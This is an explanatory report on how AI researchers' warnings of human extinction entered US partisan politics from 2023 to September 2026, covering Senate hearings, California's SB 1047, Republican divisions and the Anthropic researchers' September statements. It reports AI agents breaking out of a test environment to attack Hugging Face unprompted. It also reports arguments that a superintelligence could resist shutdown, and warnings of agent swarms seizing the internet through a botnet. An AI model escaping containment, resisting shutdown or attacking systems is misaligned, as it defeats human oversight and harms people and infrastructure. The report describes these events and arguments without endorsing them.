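# How AI researchers' public warnings of human extinction have been taken up in partisan US politics

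## Warnings and their reception in Washington before September 2026

Since 2023, scientists and executives who build artificial intelligence have publicly warned that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. Many of these warnings have come from people at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. American politicians responded slowly and, at first, without much regard to party. Congress held hearings in 2023 and passed no law. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, but the Democratic governor vetoed it after other Democrats urged him to. In 2025, Republicans disagreed over whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI, and some right-wing populists began to call for the same limits as some Democrats. Then, in September 2026, current and former Anthropic staff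 issued a cluster of warnings that reached Congress, the president and the midterm campaign within days.

### Why researchers warn of extinction and still build AI

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, explained most of the argument behind these warnings to senators in July 2023, in testimony published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). For most of the field's history, engineers understood the inner workings of what they built. Over the last decade they have turned to training, in which a company starts with a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers and has a computer tune them until the output looks right. The method works very well, but nobody can say how the finished system reaches its answers or what objectives, if any, it has. Russell gave social media as a small-scale example, in which companies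 trained algorithms to maximise clicks and the algorithms did so by manipulating users. With language models, he said, developers do not even know what the objectives are.

A weak AI system with the wrong objective is a nuisance, since people can switch it off. They might not be able to switch off a superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks. It could foresee an attempt to shut it down and act to prevent it, because it cannot reach any goal once it is off. People might then die because they stood in its way, or because it had other uses for the land and energy they depend on. Many researchers also point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. If this happens fast, AI systems could become dangerous before anyone has a way to check their aims.

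Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent much of his opening statement at the same hearing on a second route to disaster, the use of AI by people who mean harm. Making a biological weapon takes some knowledge that can't be found in textbooks or through search engines. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts and found that AI tools could provide some of this knowledge, though unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that they would provide all of it within two or three years.

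Researchers disagree about the timing as well as the danger. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor whose work underlies modern AI, told senators that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now thought it could come within a few years or decades. Two months earlier, Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist known for his criticism of current AI, had suggested fifty years at a hearing. Marcus still wanted strict regulation because of nearer harms such as disinformation and bad medical advice. Politicians could therefore support most of what the worried scientists proposed without believing in the extinction risk, and several did.

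Many people who accept the argument still work at the labs. Amodei said he would not have founded Anthropic if he did not believe AI's benefits could outweigh its risks. He hoped for a "race to the top on safety", in which one company shows that safer methods work and its rivals copy them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued that releasing a series of flawed systems gives institutions time to adapt, and that they would have no time if a company secretly built something very powerful all at once. Both positions make most sense if somebody will build the technology anyway. Some early researchers also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour and that funded much early work on AI risk. They could see a job at a lab as the most direct way to reduce the danger.

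Outsiders have often doubted the AI companies' motives. Gary Marcus reminded the Senate that OpenAI had promised at its founding to work free of any need for financial return, but had since become, in his view, largely beholden to Microsoft. A harsher suspicion is that the companies are rent-seeking, and emphasize danger to win rules that would burden smaller rivals more than themselves. This suspicion had little influence in Washington in 2023 but a good deal in 2025.

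### 2023: two hearings and one sentence

In March 2023 Elon Musk and many people working in the field signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. On 16 May the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard testimony on AI from Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by a software clone of his voice.

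The May volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) records that Blumenthal read Altman, the head of the best-known AI company, an old sentence of his that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal said his own biggest nightmare was the loss of jobs and suggested that Altman might have had that in mind. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what was. When pressed, Altman said that his industry could do significant harm to the world and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong", but he did not mention extinction in his reply.

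John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might still regulate it badly, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it, intentionally or not, "to kill all of us". He then asked the witnesses to propose specific rules in plain English. Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable systems, independent audits, and safety tests, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape.

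Lindsey Graham, the South Carolina Republican, had already reached a similar conclusion by comparing AI to nuclear power. He observed that nobody can build a reactor without a licence from a commission, and he wanted an agency that could grant and revoke AI companies' licences. When Montgomery said that IBM saw no need for a new agency, Graham told her he could not understand how she could say that. He also warned that no world body would get AI right without doing something about China. Pillsbury, a law firm that followed the hearing, listed Graham and three Democrats, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, as supporters of a federal AI agency. Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

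Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, along with Russell and the two most cited computer scientists, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. No leader from Meta had signed. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) presented the statement as the second such appeal in two months, after the March letter. That letter had asked companies to stop for a time, but the May statement committed nobody to anything, which helps to explain how the heads of three competing labs could all sign it. Few politicians signed; one was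 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree.

In his opening remarks at the subcommittee's hearing on 25 July, Senator Blumenthal told Amodei, Bengio and Russell that their written testimony described dangers including "potentially even human extinction", and said that many other experts had raised the same threat. He wanted an agency that would also fund research into countermeasures, but within minutes he returned to jobs, which he again called potentially one of the worst nightmares. The witnesses proposed remedies that went well beyond what Congress had considered for social media. Amodei wanted models to pass safety tests before any public release. Bengio asked for licences, and for secure laboratories that would study defences against rogue AI. Russell proposed requiring a kill switch that would let people slow or shut down an AI system. Operators would have to use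 it if a system broke into other computers or copied itself.

Hawley heard the same witnesses but worried about a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI and behaved like governments, which he called "the true nightmare." He first asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million and at least ten per cent of the company. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which his office published the next day, described his questioning as being about Big Tech, supply chains and jobs moving offshore.

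Senators differed over which danger they had in mind, and very little by party, but almost any danger led them to favor some kind of regulator. Blumenthal and Hawley had already introduced a bill together to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects social media platforms, and each praised the other at length. The hearing may overstate the Senate's agreement, because two critics of the technology industry ran the subcommittee and senators risk nothing by speaking at a hearing. Neither party's leaders had yet given a party cue, the signal that voters use to form a view on an unfamiliar question. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, warned in July that if Congress did not act soon, "we could decay into not just partisanship but inaction."

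The Republican Party came out against President Biden's AI policy before it came out against the warnings. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them unenforceable. That October Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation.

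### 2024: the lab employees' letter and SB 1047

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter listed a range of risks, ending with humans losing control of AI systems and potentially going extinct, but its demands concerned employees' freedom to speak about such risks. The signatories argued that the companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their own products and had little duty to disclose them, while confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet. They said ordinary whistleblower law offered little help because it protects people who report crimes, and much of what worried them was legal.

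The letter's signatories asked the companies to drop agreements that forbade criticism over risk, set up an anonymous channel to boards, regulators and independent experts, support open criticism, and not punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. It also reached conservative audiences through the Fox Business article *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'*. In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill in Congress that followed most directly from the letter. It would protect AI whistleblowers, and its co-sponsors were Hawley, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and three Democrats. Grassley had long supported protecting employees who speak up, and a senator could support the bill without taking any view on whether the employees were right.

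Two weeks after the employees' letter was released, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opened with three paragraphs from the letter and recommended the bill as a strong framework against the loss of control the employees had described. One of the bill's sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the 2023 sentence.

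SB 1047 covered only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The committee's staff said that no such model was yet known to exist. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure that it could shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm". Legislators defined that as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model's own conduct; or harm of comparable gravity. In the June version, a developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to ten per cent of the cost of developing the model, or thirty per cent for a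 repeat violation. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies under the developer's own control. The committee's staff stressed this because programmers who work with freely downloadable models feared that the state would require an off switch in all of them.

The State Senate had passed an earlier version 32–1. The serious opposition came later, much of it from Democrats in Washington. On 15 August eight California members of the US House wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose the bill. The House Science Committee Democrats list them as Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. According to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* (2024), they objected that the bill focused on the most extreme risks imaginable and neglected deepfakes and disinformation, and that the science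 of assessing AI was still at a very early stage. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement that the Longterm Wiki reproduces. Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna all represented parts of Silicon Valley, and local interest may have shaped their view, though some academics shared Lofgren's complaint that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

The bill's supporters and opponents were both unlikely groupings. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) listed Musk, prominent AI researchers and the paper's own editorial board among the supporters, along with more than 125 people from the entertainment industry, several of them prominent Democrats. Meta and OpenAI were opposed. OpenAI's chief executive had asked the US Senate for licensing fifteen months earlier, but the company now argued that such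 rules belonged at the federal level, although no federal rules were in prospect. OpenAI's opposition to the bill, which exempted small developers, is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the rent-seeking charge, that the company wanted regulation in order to hobble its smaller rivals.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, but he affirmed a duty to protect Californians from "potentially catastrophic risks" (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). The same day he signed a law requiring the state's emergency office to study AI threats to infrastructure, including any that could cause mass casualties. He objected to Wiener's use of model size as the threshold for regulation. He argued that the bill would give the public a false sense of security because it applied strict standards to a large model even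 when it did something trivial, and none to a small model used for something dangerous. Wiener's supporters were worried about abilities that no model yet had, and from that standpoint size was the best available proxy, so the dispute was about whether to regulate based on a forecast. Lofgren, in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), praised the veto and said that Congress and the administration were both moving on AI governance.

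On 29 September 2025, exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a successor bill by Wiener, SB 53. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) credited the expert report that he had commissioned after the veto. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents, and it gives their employees whistleblower protection. Its requirements are lighter than those in SB 1047.

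### 2025: Republicans divide

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 11 February, Vice President Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He also made the rent-seeking charge, saying that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, a government should wonder whether the rules serve the public or the company. His speech was the closest thing yet to a signal from Republican leaders about how the party's voters should view the warnings.

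Vance's own view was less settled than the speech suggested. In a *New York Times* interview that May, he said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI development. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was one of the former OpenAI employees behind the "right to warn" letter. Asked about a pause, Vance wondered whether China would pause too. This is the race argument, that the US must not slow AI development because China would then take the lead, and people can make it without taking a position on whether the scientists are right about extinction.

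The party's divisions became public over pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known it contained the provision and that nobody could tell what AI would be capable of in ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with him, abandoned it, and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely. The Senate adopted her amendment 99–1 on 1 July, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, casting the only vote against.

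The margin of the vote to strike the moratorium overstates how united the senators were, since Cruz himself voted to strike it once it was plainly going to fail. Blackburn was concerned about children and musicians, and had been raising the musicians' case since the May 2023 hearing, where she questioned Altman about AI songs in the style of Garth Brooks. Other Republicans disliked taking power from the states. The vote was therefore not a judgment on extinction risk, but it did show that nearly every Republican senator could vote against something the AI industry wanted, even when the White House was sympathetic to it.

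Hawley went further on 29 September, the day Newsom signed SB 53, when he again joined Blumenthal to introduce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and would fine companies that refused at least $1 million a day. The tests would cover loss-of-control scenarios, and the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill had a Republican lead sponsor and included much of what the scientists had asked for in July 2023. In public, Hawley still argued mainly from national security, civil liberties and jobs. The bill had not become law by the following summer.

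Three weeks later the coalition outside Congress became broader and more politically mixed. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that had organised the March 2023 pause letter, released its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the 2023 sentence acknowledging that the risk was grave, but they did not sign this call to ban what their labs were trying to build.

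The White House had meanwhile moved from indifference towards hostility. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, announced in August 2025 that the "doomer" narratives had proved wrong, using a usually hostile label for people who think AI may well destroy humanity. In October he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. After a second attempt to pre-empt state AI laws through Congress failed, Trump signed an executive order against them on 11 December. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funds. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, pointed out. About a week later New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, the second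 state law on frontier models, on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's.

### January to August 2026

In January 2026 Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* described two factions in Trump's Make America Great Again movement, secular techno-libertarians and religious paleo-conservatives, as irreconcilable. Bannon spoke for the paleo-conservatives. He had said on his podcast that AI must be stopped or slowed, and had compared the chief executives of the leading AI companies to the four horsemen of the apocalypse. He combined Hawley's and Hinton's complaints, that the technology was dangerous and that the wrong people owned it. The factions may not have been irreconcilable, since both still supported the president even though he had sided with the techno-libertarians.

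Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came to a head that February over limits on military use of the company's models, not over extinction. Anthropic sold its models to the military but did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that fire without human control. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to declare the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary into military systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco halted the measures while the case continued. TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*, published that September, called the attempt unsuccessful and said Trump still disliked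 Amodei as much as before. The government also briefly banned one of the company's models, according to The Indian Express (2026).

The dispute bears on the warnings because Anthropic had talked more about catastrophic risk than any other large lab. By the spring of 2026 the administration had already cast the company as an opponent for other reasons, so the White House would see anyone there who later spoke about extinction as speaking for an adversary.

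In July AI agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. TechRadar reported no injury or financial loss, but the agents had broken out of a test environment to do it. Washington had few rules that applied. Trump had cancelled Biden's order in January 2025 and, according to The Indian Express, brought in his own rules only in June 2026. TechRadar wrote that there was no federal regulation of AI at all. That is consistent with the June rules if "regulation" means statutes, since by the end of August Congress had still not passed a law that put safety duties on the frontier labs. California and New York had passed such laws, but Trump's December order had marked state AI laws for challenge in court.

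## What the lab researchers said in September 2026

Weeks before the September warnings, employees of the frontier labs had asked the government to prepare for a possible slowdown. On 28 July 2026, days after news of the attack on Hugging Face, they published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a pace across the whole field.

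The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list that evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of its 1,134 signatories, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, and 267 were anonymous. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* named Amodei and two of his co-founders among the signatories. The next day Altman told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

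The signatories did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they had called for neither a stop nor a pause, and Fortune (2026) described tools for use "if it ever becomes necessary". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this caution helped the organisers collect signatures from people who disagreed about the danger. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed while saying he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, and his colleague Leo Gao signed and wrote that the labs had to coordinate to slow down if humanity was to survive.

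The July statement kept gaining signatures. In mid-September, The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* counted the nearly 1,400 lab employees who had signed it as supporters of the slowdown that Amodei had just proposed, although the statement was a weaker request.

### From 8 to 12 September

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, in International Business Times, reproduced most of his thread. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...",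 and that executives who sounded measured in the press admitted their fear in private. He said many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they thought nobody else would act responsibly.

Coxon wrote of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic together, but he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) the next day that he had been at Anthropic for four months. He spent the rest at OpenAI, which he joined in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected that it would have to cut corners if the race continued. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly said that his thread called the labs' safety work inadequate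 to the pressure on it, not fake.

Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which means making it pursue the aims its developers intend, and was not clearly on track to get one. Axios called him the company's alignment-science lead, and Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) described him as leading the Alignment Science team. The American Conservative described a larger role, in charge of all the company's alignment efforts.

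A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, then explained why people who believe this continue to build AI. He led a team working on overseeing AI systems and said he was writing for himself, not the company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks cited commercial pressure and the fear that "less responsible" competitors would get ahead. He added that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

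Coxon compared this reasoning to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings* in an NPR interview on 10 September, published by WYSO as *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026). A company that cannot stop a rival from seeking the ring decides to take it first and be careful, but every company can reason this way about the others. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* quotes Ian Prasad Philbrick of Slate, who called it a "one-way ratchet toward greater AI risk."

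NBC published interviews with two more safety researchers on the same Thursday, and The Indian Express carried some of their remarks. Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind, said there were "no adults in the room" and that nobody was coming to save us. Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, feared AI might advance too fast for people to get organized unless they started worrying now. Both were moving to METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could be dangerous.

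Benton had called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Lichtenberg listed him among the Anthropic safety researchers who backed it, though he had already left the company by then. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton 2026), posted on 11 September, he said that he had left two weeks earlier and had planned to write about it eventually, but that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more immediately. "Humanity may not survive this transition," he wrote. He blamed competition across the industry, and thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's.

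In response, an Anthropic spokesperson told reporters on Thursday that the company would keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities and was interested in working with others on the pace of releases. Altman told his staff that week that OpenAI was open to slowing down, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Indian Express. But OpenAI had told reporters on the day Coxon resigned that it was training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, Nolan reported.

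On Saturday 12 September, Amodei went further than his spokesperson, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement. He also thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, and that the same behavior from more capable agents could be catastrophic. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

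Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he said, researchers could learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

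Amodei's plan had three parts. First, each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help with this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that "pacing does not mean halting model training". He wanted companies to take enough time over safety and outsiders to confirm that they had.

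Altman and Musk agreed the same day, according to *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026). But the three men had not committed to the same thing. Altman, who had been talking about pacing since July, said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk endorsed the call but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would do little about Amodei's main worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

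Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the call for coordination coming from Anthropic, which was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Karpf agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. The leader in a race has an obvious interest in everyone slowing down together, and Amodei presented coordination as a way to do the safety work without giving up commercial advantage. His proposal to bring in outside evaluators and governments addresses part of Karpf's objection.

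### Who claimed what

The September statements contain at least five separate claims, and hardly anyone made all of them.

| Speaker | Could AI cause extinction? | Probability | Timing | Do colleagues agree? | Slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Yes | None given | By 2030, as the belief of AI's builders | Yes, often only in private | Yes; suggested a temporary ban on improving capabilities |
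| Hubinger | Yes | Above 10% | Within ten years | Yes | No proposal in his quoted replies |
| Marks | Yes, or something similarly bad | None given | Possibly within a few years | Yes, and senior staff worry more | No proposal in his quoted posts |
| Benton | Yes | None given | AI smarter than any human within about two years | Called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" | Wanted much more preparation |
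| Amodei's essay | Warned of lost control and catastrophic damage | None given | Internet-wide botnet in 6–12 months | Cited similar incidents across the industry | Yes |
| July signatories | Not mentioned | None given | AI research perhaps close to automation | Over 1,100 signed at launch | Asked for the tools only |

Axios opened its report by saying three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI "could destroy humans this decade". Only Coxon had used that deadline, and he attributed it to the people building AI. Hubinger had given a ten-year period, which runs to 2036. Marks said "the next few years" and included outcomes short of extinction. A reader who combined the most striking parts of these warnings would conclude that there was a better than 10% chance of everyone dying by 2030, which none of the researchers had said.

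Hubinger's figure was also less novel than the reaction implied. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of AI. Hubinger was more pessimistic, because his estimate covered only ten years and the survey had no such limit. His number is a personal judgment, and he did not present it as a calculation.

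Nobody had polled the labs, so it is hard to say how many of the people building AI share the belief. Mowshowitz reproduced a rough count from 28 July in which signatories of the employees' statement made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These figures understate concern among researchers, because the staff totals include non-researchers such as lawyers and sales staff, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. They also overstate agreement with Coxon, because employees could sign without believing in extinction. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought that a substantial group of lab employees held views like Coxon's but was not sure they were a majority. He considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, and thought that a "religious energy" at the labs, especially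 at Anthropic, distorted their employees' forecasts.

### Why these warnings travelled further than earlier ones

Coxon was less senior than several people who had already left labs over safety, but drew far more views on X. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about a million views in two days. Lichtenberg compared these figures with Coxon's, which passed 115 million by Wednesday and 150 million by Thursday, according to Axios and Fortune (2026). X counts views rather than individual viewers.

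Many commentators were impressed that Coxon had spoken against his own financial interest. Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left two months short. This weakens the suspicion that he was advertising for Anthropic, which Nolan reported was preparing a share sale that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. But Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, which was preparing its own share sale, so he could still gain from hype about AI or lose from a crackdown on it. He didn't reveal what he had given up until Wednesday, when his post already had more than 115 million views, so his sacrifice can't have started the post's spread, though it may have helped his credibility afterwards.

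Support from people still at Anthropic is a better explanation, especially for the interest in Washington. Reporters no longer had to rely on one departed employee who had been there four months. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies more shocking than the resignation. Unlike the current OpenAI employees who signed the "right to warn" letter, Hubinger used his name, and he said that his employer had no plan. Altman and Amodei had been on the record about extinction since 2023, but it was new for current staff to put the risk so bluntly and give a number.

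Coxon himself credited timing. In a WIRED interview summarised by Gizmodo, he pointed to recent cases of AI systems escaping their test environments. The most serious was the Hugging Face attack, which the agents carried out without being told to. Doubters now had a real example of AI acting against its developers' wishes, which Leike and Sharma could not have offered them. Lambert thought the incident and OpenAI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics had made it possible for a warning to spread where earlier ones had not. But the employees' statement in July came right after the incident, had far more senior signatories, and caused much less alarm. The incident probably made people more willing to listen, but they still needed someone to describe the danger in words they would repeat.

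The election, eight weeks after Coxon's post, gave politicians a reason to respond quickly. The House had only four working days left before it, as Solender (2026) noted in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, so candidates could demand action without agreeing on a bill. An approaching election does not by itself explain the response, because Leike's resignation and the "right to warn" letter both came within six months of a presidential election. By 2026, however, voters had a more immediate grievance against the AI industry, which was its data centres. Lichtenberg cited a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% opposed building them rapidly and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Majorities had turned against data centres in February and March, at about the time of Sharma's warning and well after Leike's.

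Planning and luck also helped the post spread. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert called this opportunistic media coordination, found no sign of a mass political campaign, and doubted that anyone involved had expected such a response. Lichtenberg cited Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of the availability cascade. In such a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true, so a post's reach is poor evidence of its merit once it has passed some threshold of attention.

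Several of these factors probably combined. Voters already distrusted the industry, the summer's incidents had made rogue AI easier to imagine, and Coxon's wording was easy to repeat. His former colleagues then made it difficult for the press to dismiss him, and the election made it risky for politicians to ignore him. A single case cannot show how much each factor mattered.

### How the researchers qualified their words

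Hubinger qualified his claim almost at once. NDTV reported that he thought the risk from present models was low but was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying, "Right now there's no risk of extinction," as quoted by International Business Times. He said current models might do a lot of damage to infrastructure but were not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity. These qualifications spread much less widely than the original posts.

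Coxon was just as worried about the near future. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told WIRED that Anthropic colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time". He usually distinguished between things getting out of control and humans going extinct.

When the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "doomer posting", he told *Time* that the word was "kind of insane", because anyone could look up what the chief executives had said in public. He told Axios that the word "doom" was "kind of silly", and he answered the accusation of marketing by saying that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

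On 17 September, Coxon appeared on the PBS NewsHour as OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). In early October, he told Jon Stewart on *The Daily Show* that people inside Anthropic were asking whether the model they would train in a year's time could take over the world. Their answer was "probably not", according to RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026).

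## How left-leaning and right-leaning outlets reported the warnings

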